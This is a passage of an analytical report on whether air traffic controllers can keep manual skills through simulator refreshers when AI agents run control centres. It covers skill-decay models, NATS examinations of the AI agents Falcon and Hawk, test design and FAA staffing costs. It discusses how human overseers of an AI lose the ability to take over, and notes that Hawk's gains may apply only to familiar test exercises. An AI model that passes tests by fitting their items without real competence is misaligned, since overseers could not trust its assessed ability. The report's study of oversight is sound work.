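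Nearly all the controllers who worked through the pandemic had years of experience controlling traffic manually, so their recovery is a poor guide to how controllers who qualified alongside an AI agent would cope.

The pandemic does not show that simulators can replace regular live practice, although it gives no sign that relying on them for a time was dangerous. Providers used simulators to keep controllers in practice until live traffic could do so again, and LVNL wound down its extra sessions. At an AI-run centre, controllers could not expect to return to regular live practice.

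### Evidence from cockpits and clinics

Two studies of airline pilots flying by hand, both cited by Gan and Gan, provide better evidence about how often people need to practise. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a precision approach, in which the pilot follows a narrow path down to the runway. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience or time since flight school.

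Airlines send their pilots back to the simulator at regular intervals, so the pilots in these studies had presumably all had occasional training. Recent flying still made a difference to their hand-flying, which suggests that those sessions were not enough to keep everyone at the same level. The result also counts against the idea that a long career protects a skill by itself. On this evidence, a controller with 20 years' experience who has spent the past year supervising an agent might do worse than a less experienced colleague who separates aircraft every week.

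This comparison is limited because the researchers didn't decide who flew often, and pilots who land several times a day may differ from long-haul crews in age, aircraft or working hours. The researchers also didn't give the less practised pilots extra simulator sessions to see whether they caught up. The pilots in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* kept their handling skills better than their ability to navigate without the computer, so controllers' skills, which are mostly mental, may fade faster than hand-flying.

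The study of bowel examinations described earlier (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of working beside AI. Doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI assistance became routine.

These doctors still did the examinations themselves, and the software only helped them notice things. They must also have done some examinations without the software, because the later rate was measured on unaided examinations. If the fall does reflect lost skill, a full workload with AI's help and some unaided work were not enough to prevent it. A controller who supervises an agent would be doing even less of the job.

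But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that it can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer growths, although they would need to have had about a fifth fewer to explain the whole drop. Or doctors who had got used to the software may have looked less carefully when it was off. A reminder might correct that straight away, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. The study gives reason to worry about supervision, but it didn't include occasional training without AI, so it can't show whether a refresher would help.

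### What simulators do better

In medicine, there is good evidence that simulation can teach specific skills better than traditional clinical training. McGaghie and colleagues (2011), whom Gan and Gan also cite, found this for simulation with deliberate practice, which means working repeatedly on a particular weakness with feedback each time. In traditional training, what students practise depends more on which patients happen to come in.

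On a quiet night, a controller might not meet one difficult conflict in four hours of live traffic. A simulator can present the same conflict, such as one aircraft climbing through another's level, five times in a morning. One run can include a slow climb, another a strong wind and another a missed radio call, and an instructor can stop the exercise to discuss what went wrong. The simulator can also present an engine failure, which would be dangerous to stage with a real aircraft.

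Simulator training can come close to matching live work in the number of conflicts a controller handles. In the invented sector used earlier, a controller working the British figure of 14 hours a month would handle 42 conflicts a month, or 504 a year. If a script included 12 conflicts an hour, a five-day course with 30 hours in the simulator could provide 360, or 71 per cent of the live total, in far fewer hours. At that rate, one three-and-a-half-hour exercise each month would provide all 42.

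However, a conflict every five minutes is unusual, and controllers who always expect one get plenty of practice in solving conflicts but little in spotting the one pair of aircraft that matters among dozens. Some sessions would therefore have to be long and fairly uneventful, which would use up much of the time the heavier scripts save. The annual course would also leave a gap of almost a year before the next 360 conflicts.

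Navies use frequent simulated practice to maintain skills they hope never to need. Vink, a former naval commander, recalls that warships typically held two fire exercises, a flood exercise and three sessions on technical breakdowns every week. Their crews might go through a nine-month deployment without a real fire. The example supports the idea that drills can substitute for live experience, but a controller who trains for five days a year gets far less repetition than these crews, who lived on board.

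The 56 controllers in the pandemic survey rated simulator sessions among the highest of the methods for dealing with fading skills, along with checklists and face-to-face briefings. This is some evidence that controllers would take simulator training seriously, but people can enjoy a session, feel more confident and still have trouble with a busy sector three months later.

The medical results also apply more narrowly than they first appear to, because they come from people learning specific skills that they could then use on patients. An experienced controller at an AI-run centre would be trying to maintain all the skills of the job, with no chance to use them between sessions. Gan and Gan accept that exercises may replace routine work but say that someone has to check, task by task, whether the exercises cover the same range of cases.

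### Whether the gains last and carry over

A simulator session can replace live practice only if its benefits last until the next session and carry over to real traffic. Neither is well established for controllers.

Studies of people who are not controllers suggest that the benefits of training fade. Even the Bochum students who had a practical refresher had lost some of their skill two weeks after their original training. Extra practice in one block may not help for long either. In one laboratory experiment, 465 male students practised keeping a moving target centred, some for one hour and some for eight. Those with more practice generally did better, but after two years without practice the groups did equally well. The students in both studies were beginners, and an experienced controller should keep more of what a session restores.

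More encouragingly, the older instructor in the Dutch experiment met the standard three and a half months after five practice sessions. But the test used the same kind of simulator as the practice, so it is weak evidence of how well the instructor would handle real traffic.

To qualify, trainee controllers work live traffic for months after their simulator assessment, which suggests that simulator skills carry over only in part. But trainees are new to the real sector, and someone who once worked there for ten years would probably find the move from simulator to live traffic much easier.

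NERL, the part of Britain's NATS that runs en route control, planned to reduce live training but did not propose to end it. Its *Palamon update* (2022) proposed spending £15 million on training and simulators to reduce dependence on the live environment. NERL expected better simulators to handle more of the training, and it hoped to shorten training and lower the cost of each trainee. The document describes a plan, so it contains no evidence that trainees would reach the same standard.

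A simulator can consistently teach controllers the wrong lesson. Simulated aircraft climb according to a computer model of their type. If the model climbs slightly too fast, a controller who trains only in the simulator will gradually learn to expect that rate, and may leave too little room when a real, heavily loaded aircraft climbs more slowly. Today's controllers correct such errors on their next shift, but at an AI-run centre the errors might go unnoticed until the AI agent stopped working.

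Real traffic also changes after staff write a simulator exercise. NATS found that in the emptier skies of the pandemic, aircraft took more short cuts and direct routes, and private pilots asked more often to cross controlled airspace. Distancing rules stopped controllers from leaning over to settle a handover face to face. These changes happened within about a year, so an exercise from 2019 would have prepared a controller for traffic and working habits that no longer existed. A unit that relied on simulators would have to keep rebuilding its exercises from recent recordings.

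### Which skills need live work

On balance, the evidence suggests that occasional training cannot replace live practice altogether, but the case is weaker for emergencies and other rare procedures, which controllers hardly ever practise live. Units already depend on the simulator for these, and adding more simulator training is sensible as long as the exercises vary. However, today's controllers also bring well-practised everyday skills to an emergency. If they had to struggle with the ordinary traffic at the same time, rehearsing the emergency procedure well might not be enough.

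Resolving conflicts in heavy traffic is the skill that matters most after an agent fails, and the hardest one for which to justify replacing live practice with occasional training. Simulators have a strong advantage because they can provide many more conflicts per hour than real traffic does. But recent practice mattered even among pilots who presumably also had regular simulator training, and no group of controllers has ever kept this skill through simulator sessions alone. Frequent sessions might work, but five days a year looks risky. Some live practice, in traffic heavy enough to be useful, is the safer choice until someone has tested simulator training without it.

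Coordination is somewhere in between, because colleagues can play the controllers of neighbouring sectors in an exercise, though they may be more patient than the real controllers. Local knowledge seems least suited to an annual course, since it goes out of date and controllers learn much of it from each other. The table shows what occasional simulator training could do for each skill if controllers did not regularly control live traffic manually.

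| Skill | Occasional simulator training | Evidence in its favour | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare procedures | Probably suffices if exercises vary | Units already rely on it, because live work seldom offers any practice | Today's controllers also have fresh everyday skills |
| Conflict resolution under load | Helps, but untested as a replacement | Scripts can supply many conflicts in a short time | Recent live practice predicts pilots' manual skill, and nobody has tested controllers who train only in simulators |
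| Coordination | Probably helps, but untested as a replacement | Colleagues can play neighbouring sectors | Real working arrangements change, and real neighbours may be busy |
| Local knowledge | Untested, and unlikely to suffice with old scripts | Exercises built from recent recordings could show current traffic | Recordings leave out much of what controllers learn from one another |

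## Calculating and testing how much practice is enough

A centre that combined live practice with simulator sessions would still have to decide how often each controller needed them. It would need a required level of skill, an estimate of how fast the skill fades, and a test of whether controllers still meet the requirement. In September 2026, Gan and Gan (an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research) published a model that connects the three. The model covers people who check automated work in general and contains no air traffic data. The closest example of such a test is the one NATS gives its trainees and has tried on AI agents. The costs below come from today's American controllers, none of whom works beside such an agent.

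### What survives and what practice adds

Gan and Gan treat skill as a stock that shrinks unless people replenish it. A person's skill next month is what remains of today's skill plus what practice and training add. New training takes effect only after a delay, and until then people must rely on the skill they already have and any training already under way.

In their example, a skill level of 1 is just enough, people lose 10 per cent of their remaining skill each period, and training that starts when the automation fails first helps four periods later. People therefore have to rely on their old skill for four periods, starting with the one in which the automation fails. If they start at 1, they fall below the requirement in the second period, to 0.90, and then to 0.81 and 0.729. Because the first period comes before any loss, skill shrinks only three times, so to have 1 left in the fourth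 period they must start at 1/0.9³, or 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.

Retraining after a failure matters less for controllers than it does in this example. A takeover lasts minutes, which is too short for retraining to help. If the agent stayed off for months, controllers would recover some skill by separating aircraft by hand every day, and Gan and Gan accept that this would lower the starting level people need. But an agent can also fail the day before a controller's next refresher, and the same arithmetic can be used to calculate how skilled the controller must be after the previous refresher.

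### How often to refresh

As a hypothetical example, suppose a controller loses 5 per cent of their remaining skill each month. If refreshers are six months apart, each one must bring the controller to 1/0.95⁶, or 1.36, times the required level for them to still meet it just before the next session. With monthly refreshers, the figure is 1/0.95, or 1.05.

Gan and Gan measure skill by how well people tell real errors from harmless cases, so 36 per cent more skill can be expressed as rates of detection and false alarms. The table assumes that a controller without the agent must detect 90 per cent of conflicts while reacting needlessly to only 5 per cent of harmless pairs of aircraft. It uses Gan and Gan's formula and their illustrative value for what an untrained person could detect.

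| Time between refreshers | Skill needed straight after each one | Conflicts the controller must then detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.05 times the requirement | 91% |
| 3 months | 1.17 times | 93% |
| 6 months | 1.36 times | 96% |
| 12 months | 1.85 times | 99% |

A yearly course would have to make controllers nearly perfect for them to still be adequate a year later. Frequent sessions also need to add less skill in total, because someone trained far above the requirement loses more skill each month. Twelve monthly sessions would have to add a total of 0.63 a year, compared with 0.85 for one yearly session. The difference is small enough that the extra briefings and travel could cancel it out.

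The result depends heavily on the rate of loss. A course that leaves controllers at 1.36 times the requirement keeps them at or above it for six months if they lose 5 per cent a month, 15 months if they lose 2 per cent, and just under three if they lose 10 per cent. A unit that assumed 2 per cent when the true rate was 10 would hold its next course a year late. The calculation also assumes that people lose the same share every month, which may not be true of experts. Each skill fades at its own rate, so the interval would have to be based on the fastest-fading skill that controllers need in a takeover.

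### Better software, weaker people

Improving the software can leave people less able to manage without it. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their automated checkers. Each chose the amount of practice and training that minimised its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. People lost 15 per cent of their skill each period.

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
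|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers about checking are illustrative, and nobody measured them in an organisation. People with no training for the task would detect 12.6 per cent, so people who had worked with the best checker would not do much better than untrained people when that checker failed.

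The third organisation drops practice even though it foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm. It misses fewer errors than the organisation with the weakest checker over a long run (8.8 per cent against 15.0 per cent), but more during interruptions (41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent).

An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it detects 23 per cent of errors at the start of a failure if it bears 30 per cent of the harm, compared with 50 per cent if it bears all of it. This could apply to a control centre, since passengers and airlines would suffer most of the harm from a collision.

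Gan and Gan also calculate how much a rule that people must always be able to detect at least half the errors unaided would add to costs. It adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15 per cent. A regulator who waited for agents to become excellent before setting such a minimum would therefore be asking centres to restore practice they had already dropped.

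Several of the simulation's assumptions fit air traffic control badly. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, and no centre would use an agent that unreliable. Rarer failures would give a cost-conscious organisation even less reason to pay for practice, so the simulation probably understates the problem. But the simulated organisations can drop practice altogether, whereas regulators could require a minimum of manual work.

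The simulation also assumes that people and software supply separate evidence, but controllers and an agent that used the same wrong wind forecast would make some of the same mistakes. Another assumption is that more of one makes the other less valuable, yet some tools make skilled people more useful. For instance, a display of projected flight paths might help an experienced controller far more than a novice, and better software would then be a reason to keep people in practice.

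Finally, Gan and Gan model only error detection. They leave out response time, situational awareness and coordination between people, all of which matter in a takeover. A centre could still use their reasoning to see where its incentives lead, but it would have to measure its own controllers to get usable numbers.

### A test without the agent

To measure unaided performance, a unit has to switch the agent off and see how controllers manage. It could do this safely in a simulator, using recorded traffic from their own sector at the level they would have to handle after a failure, and it should count only the first attempt.

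Controllers should also not know the date of the test in advance, or they may practise for it the week before. A unit could announce that everyone will have a test within the next two months without naming the day. The controller would arrive for an ordinary shift and be sent to the simulator, while a spare colleague covered the position. A unit with no spare staff could not do this. Its managers would also have a reason to mark generously, because a controller who failed would need time off the sector to retrain.

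The simulator can record when the controller acted on each conflict, how much time was left, how close the aircraft came to each other and whether they left the sector at the agreed level. The unit needs instructors to judge whether the controller's plan was sound or just lucky, because the simulator cannot easily measure that.

### How NATS and its partners tested AI agents

Carvell and colleagues adapted the practical examination from NATS's Basic course, which is based on the British regulator's requirements. The candidate controls traffic in three half-hour exercises that NATS does not reveal until the examination. An instructor watches each one and writes a report, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

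A certified assessor then reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but repeated errors or flawed technique may. Candidates must be marked satisfactory in every competency.

The team tested the agents on four of the course's six competencies, leaving out communication and human factors. In January 2025, an agent called Falcon, which searches for efficient routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. Another agent, Hawk, which follows rules drawn partly from interviews with experts, was not satisfactory in any of the four. In August 2025, after revisions, Hawk was satisfactory in all four except safety.

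The safety results show why a unit shouldn't rely on simulator data alone. Neither agent let aircraft lose separation in the runs the assessors commented on, but the assessors found one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six occasions when it had failed to ensure that aircraft would stay apart. A program that counted only losses of separation would have missed these errors.

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree. They replayed 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors marked each one. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. The instructors were about equally consistent for people and agents.

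The team describes this reliability of 0.59 as strong agreement. It is good enough to separate competent from poor performance, but a unit tracking one controller's skill over several years would be unwise to rely on a single instructor's scores. By a standard formula, averaging three instructors' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.8.

The Basic examination would be too easy for qualified controllers, who would need harder exercises set in their own sector. Four grades are also too coarse to show a loss of 5 per cent. The simulated aircraft must also fly correctly, because errors in their paths can add or remove conflicts from a test. Carvell and colleagues compared their simulator with the one at the NATS college, and in each exercise at least 92 per cent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths. This compares two simulators, so it does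 not show how closely either matches real aircraft.

### Counting false alarms

Like the exercises for silent errors, a test of unaided control has to count needless interventions as well as missed conflicts. Gan and Gan combine the two in a standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations and subtracts the second from the first.

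Suppose one controller detects 90 per cent of conflicts and intervenes in 5 per cent of harmless cases. Their d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A colleague who detects 95 per cent but intervenes in 30 per cent of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2.2. The colleague misses fewer conflicts only by being more cautious, and is worse at telling which pairs of aircraft need attention.

Deciding what counts as a harmless case takes some judgement. If a test included every pair of aircraft on opposite sides of the sector, everyone would have an excellent false-alarm rate, so it should count only pairs that pass fairly close, perhaps six to ten miles apart. The count also has to allow for the fail-safe instructions that NATS teaches. If the stop at 34,000 feet were marked as a false alarm because BAW123 would have cleared AEU666 easily, controllers would be penalised for doing what they were taught.

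Extra caution is also sensible straight after a failure. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that has lost its intermediate checker detects 50.0 per cent of errors when people accept false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless cases, and 78.9 per cent when they accept them in 20 per cent. Controllers could do something similar by stopping more climbs until they had a clear picture of the traffic. This would use more fuel, delay flights and fill the radio frequency, so a unit should test whether controllers can still manage a busy sector while working this way.

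The same test can show whether controllers defer to the agent. The unit would score controllers alone, the agent alone, and the two together. In the intermediate case, the checker alone would detect about 80 per cent of errors, and controllers and checker together should detect 91 per cent. If together they detected only 80 per cent, the controllers would be adding nothing. They might be approving whatever the software proposed, or both might be relying on the same information.

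### How many conflicts a test needs

Three half-hour exercises contain too few conflicts to assess one controller reliably. If each has six conflicts, 18 in all, and the pass mark is 16, a controller who normally detects 90 per cent of conflicts would fail about 27 per cent of the time by chance. One whose detection rate had fallen to 80 per cent would pass about 27 per cent of the time. With 100 conflicts and a pass mark of 86, those error rates drop to about 7 and 8 per cent, but at 12 conflicts an hour the test would last more than eight hours.

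Gan and Gan similarly conclude that a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases could distinguish people who detect half of all errors from people who detect 90 per cent. It could not reliably show one person's loss of skill over a single period.

Short clips can fit more cases into a day. A controller could watch two minutes of traffic, then say which pairs of aircraft need action and what to do. At 20 clips an hour, five hours would provide 100. But clips can't show whether someone falls behind in heavy traffic or forgets an unfinished climb, so the unit would still need some full exercises.

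Small tests are much more useful for a whole group. If 60 controllers each face 18 conflicts, the centre has 1,080 results. A fall in the average score from 90 to 86 per cent between two equally hard rounds would then be unlikely to be due to chance. The centre could use the average to adjust everyone's training interval, and retest the lowest-scoring controllers before deciding anything about them.

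Group results would also provide the missing rate of skill loss. A centre could retest some controllers after one month, some after three and some after six, and record how much manual control each had done in between. On Gan and Gan's scale, a drop from 10 to 7.35 in six months with no practice would mean a loss of 5 per cent a month. Gan and Gan warn that random error in the first score makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. Someone who scores unusually well by luck will tend to score lower next time without having forgotten anything. Their remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for chance in the other.

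### Teaching to the test

If 60 controllers took the same hidden exercise over two months, the last of them would know what was coming, because people on a watch talk to each other. A unit would need many versions with different aircraft, timings and weather. It could mix a few familiar exercises with new ones to check whether controllers were just learning the test, which would show up as scores rising on the familiar exercises and staying flat on the new ones.

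Hawk may be an example. Its developers changed it after reading the assessors' comments on the January examination, and Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises. Hawk learned to find conflicts earlier and get aircraft to their agreed levels, but some of the improvement may apply only to the traffic in those exercises. The team plans to release an open training sector with automatically generated scenarios, which would make it easier to test an agent or a person on unfamiliar ones.

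Instructors can also prepare controllers too narrowly even if no one has seen the test exercises. If every test contains crossing conflicts and none contains one aircraft catching up with another, refresher courses will gradually focus more on crossings. Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well controllers detect those types of error. They also want tests to use the situations controllers would face in a failure. If an agent is most likely to fail in unusual weather, a test set on a clear day will make controllers look readier than they are.

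### What a training day costs

Training and testing both take controllers away from traffic, and the United States is already short of them. The FAA's workforce plan for 2026 to 2028 reports about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, 12 per cent below the target of 12,563. Giving each of them one extra training day a year would take up about 11,000 shifts. According to the National Academies, a controller handles traffic on an average of 208 shifts a year, so each extra day would remove about half a per cent of the workforce's time on traffic, equal to a year's work by about 53 controllers.

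| Extra training per controller each year | Share of duty lost | Equivalent number of controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 53 |
| 5 days | 2.4% | 264 |
| 12 days | 5.8% | 635 |

Monthly full-day refreshers would use up the whole increase in certified controllers shown in the last row. The FAA expects to have 618 more at the end of fiscal year 2028 than it had three years earlier. The agency hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*), but they will take years to qualify.

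In the meantime, facilities would probably cover the missing shifts with overtime. Cooper, in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe*, reports 2.2 million overtime hours in 2024 at a cost of $200 million, or about $91 an hour. The FAA's plan puts that year's cost at $236 million, which would make it about $107 an hour. Covering one training day for 11,000 people takes 88,000 hours, so it would cost roughly $8 million to $9.5 million, not counting simulators, instructors and pseudo-pilots. That is modest beside the $259 million the FAA spent on overtime in 2025. But the agency says chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout, and tired controllers would get less from the training.

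National staffing averages don't show which facilities would find it hardest to spare controllers for a training day. The National Academies found 19 of the largest facilities 15 per cent below their earlier staffing targets. In September 2025 the New York approach facility had 112 certified controllers against a 2026 target of 160. A facility like that might have to limit traffic to release people for training, while a well-staffed tower could release them on a quiet afternoon. An older FAA plan cites a National Academies review suggesting that managers could avoid scheduling training on the busiest days.

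The target itself is disputed. It was 14,633 before the 2026 plan, which would make the shortfall about 25 per cent. Most of the reduction appears to come from one assumption. The FAA calculates how many controllers it needs by multiplying the number required on a busy day by a factor that allows for days off, leave, training and other duties. The plan cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which by itself would reduce a target of about 14,400 to 12,563. The controllers' union took no part in the plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The union had already rejected the underlying method in NATCA's *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025), calling it the root cause of the staffing crisis. The lower factor leaves less room for extra training days, and adding them would raise the target again.

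Short sessions within ordinary shifts might require much less extra staff time. In 2025, American controllers spent four hours of each shift handling traffic and an average of 1.20 hours on other duties. Another 2.30 hours counted as available time, not including an hour for lunch and breaks. A one-hour exercise each month would use about 2.5 per cent of that available time over a year. Some of it falls at night or serves as cover for busy spells, so a facility couldn't use all of it for training. The FAA also wants to use these hours to raise time spent handling traffic from four hours a shift to five, which it says would be enough to meet its staffing target without more people.
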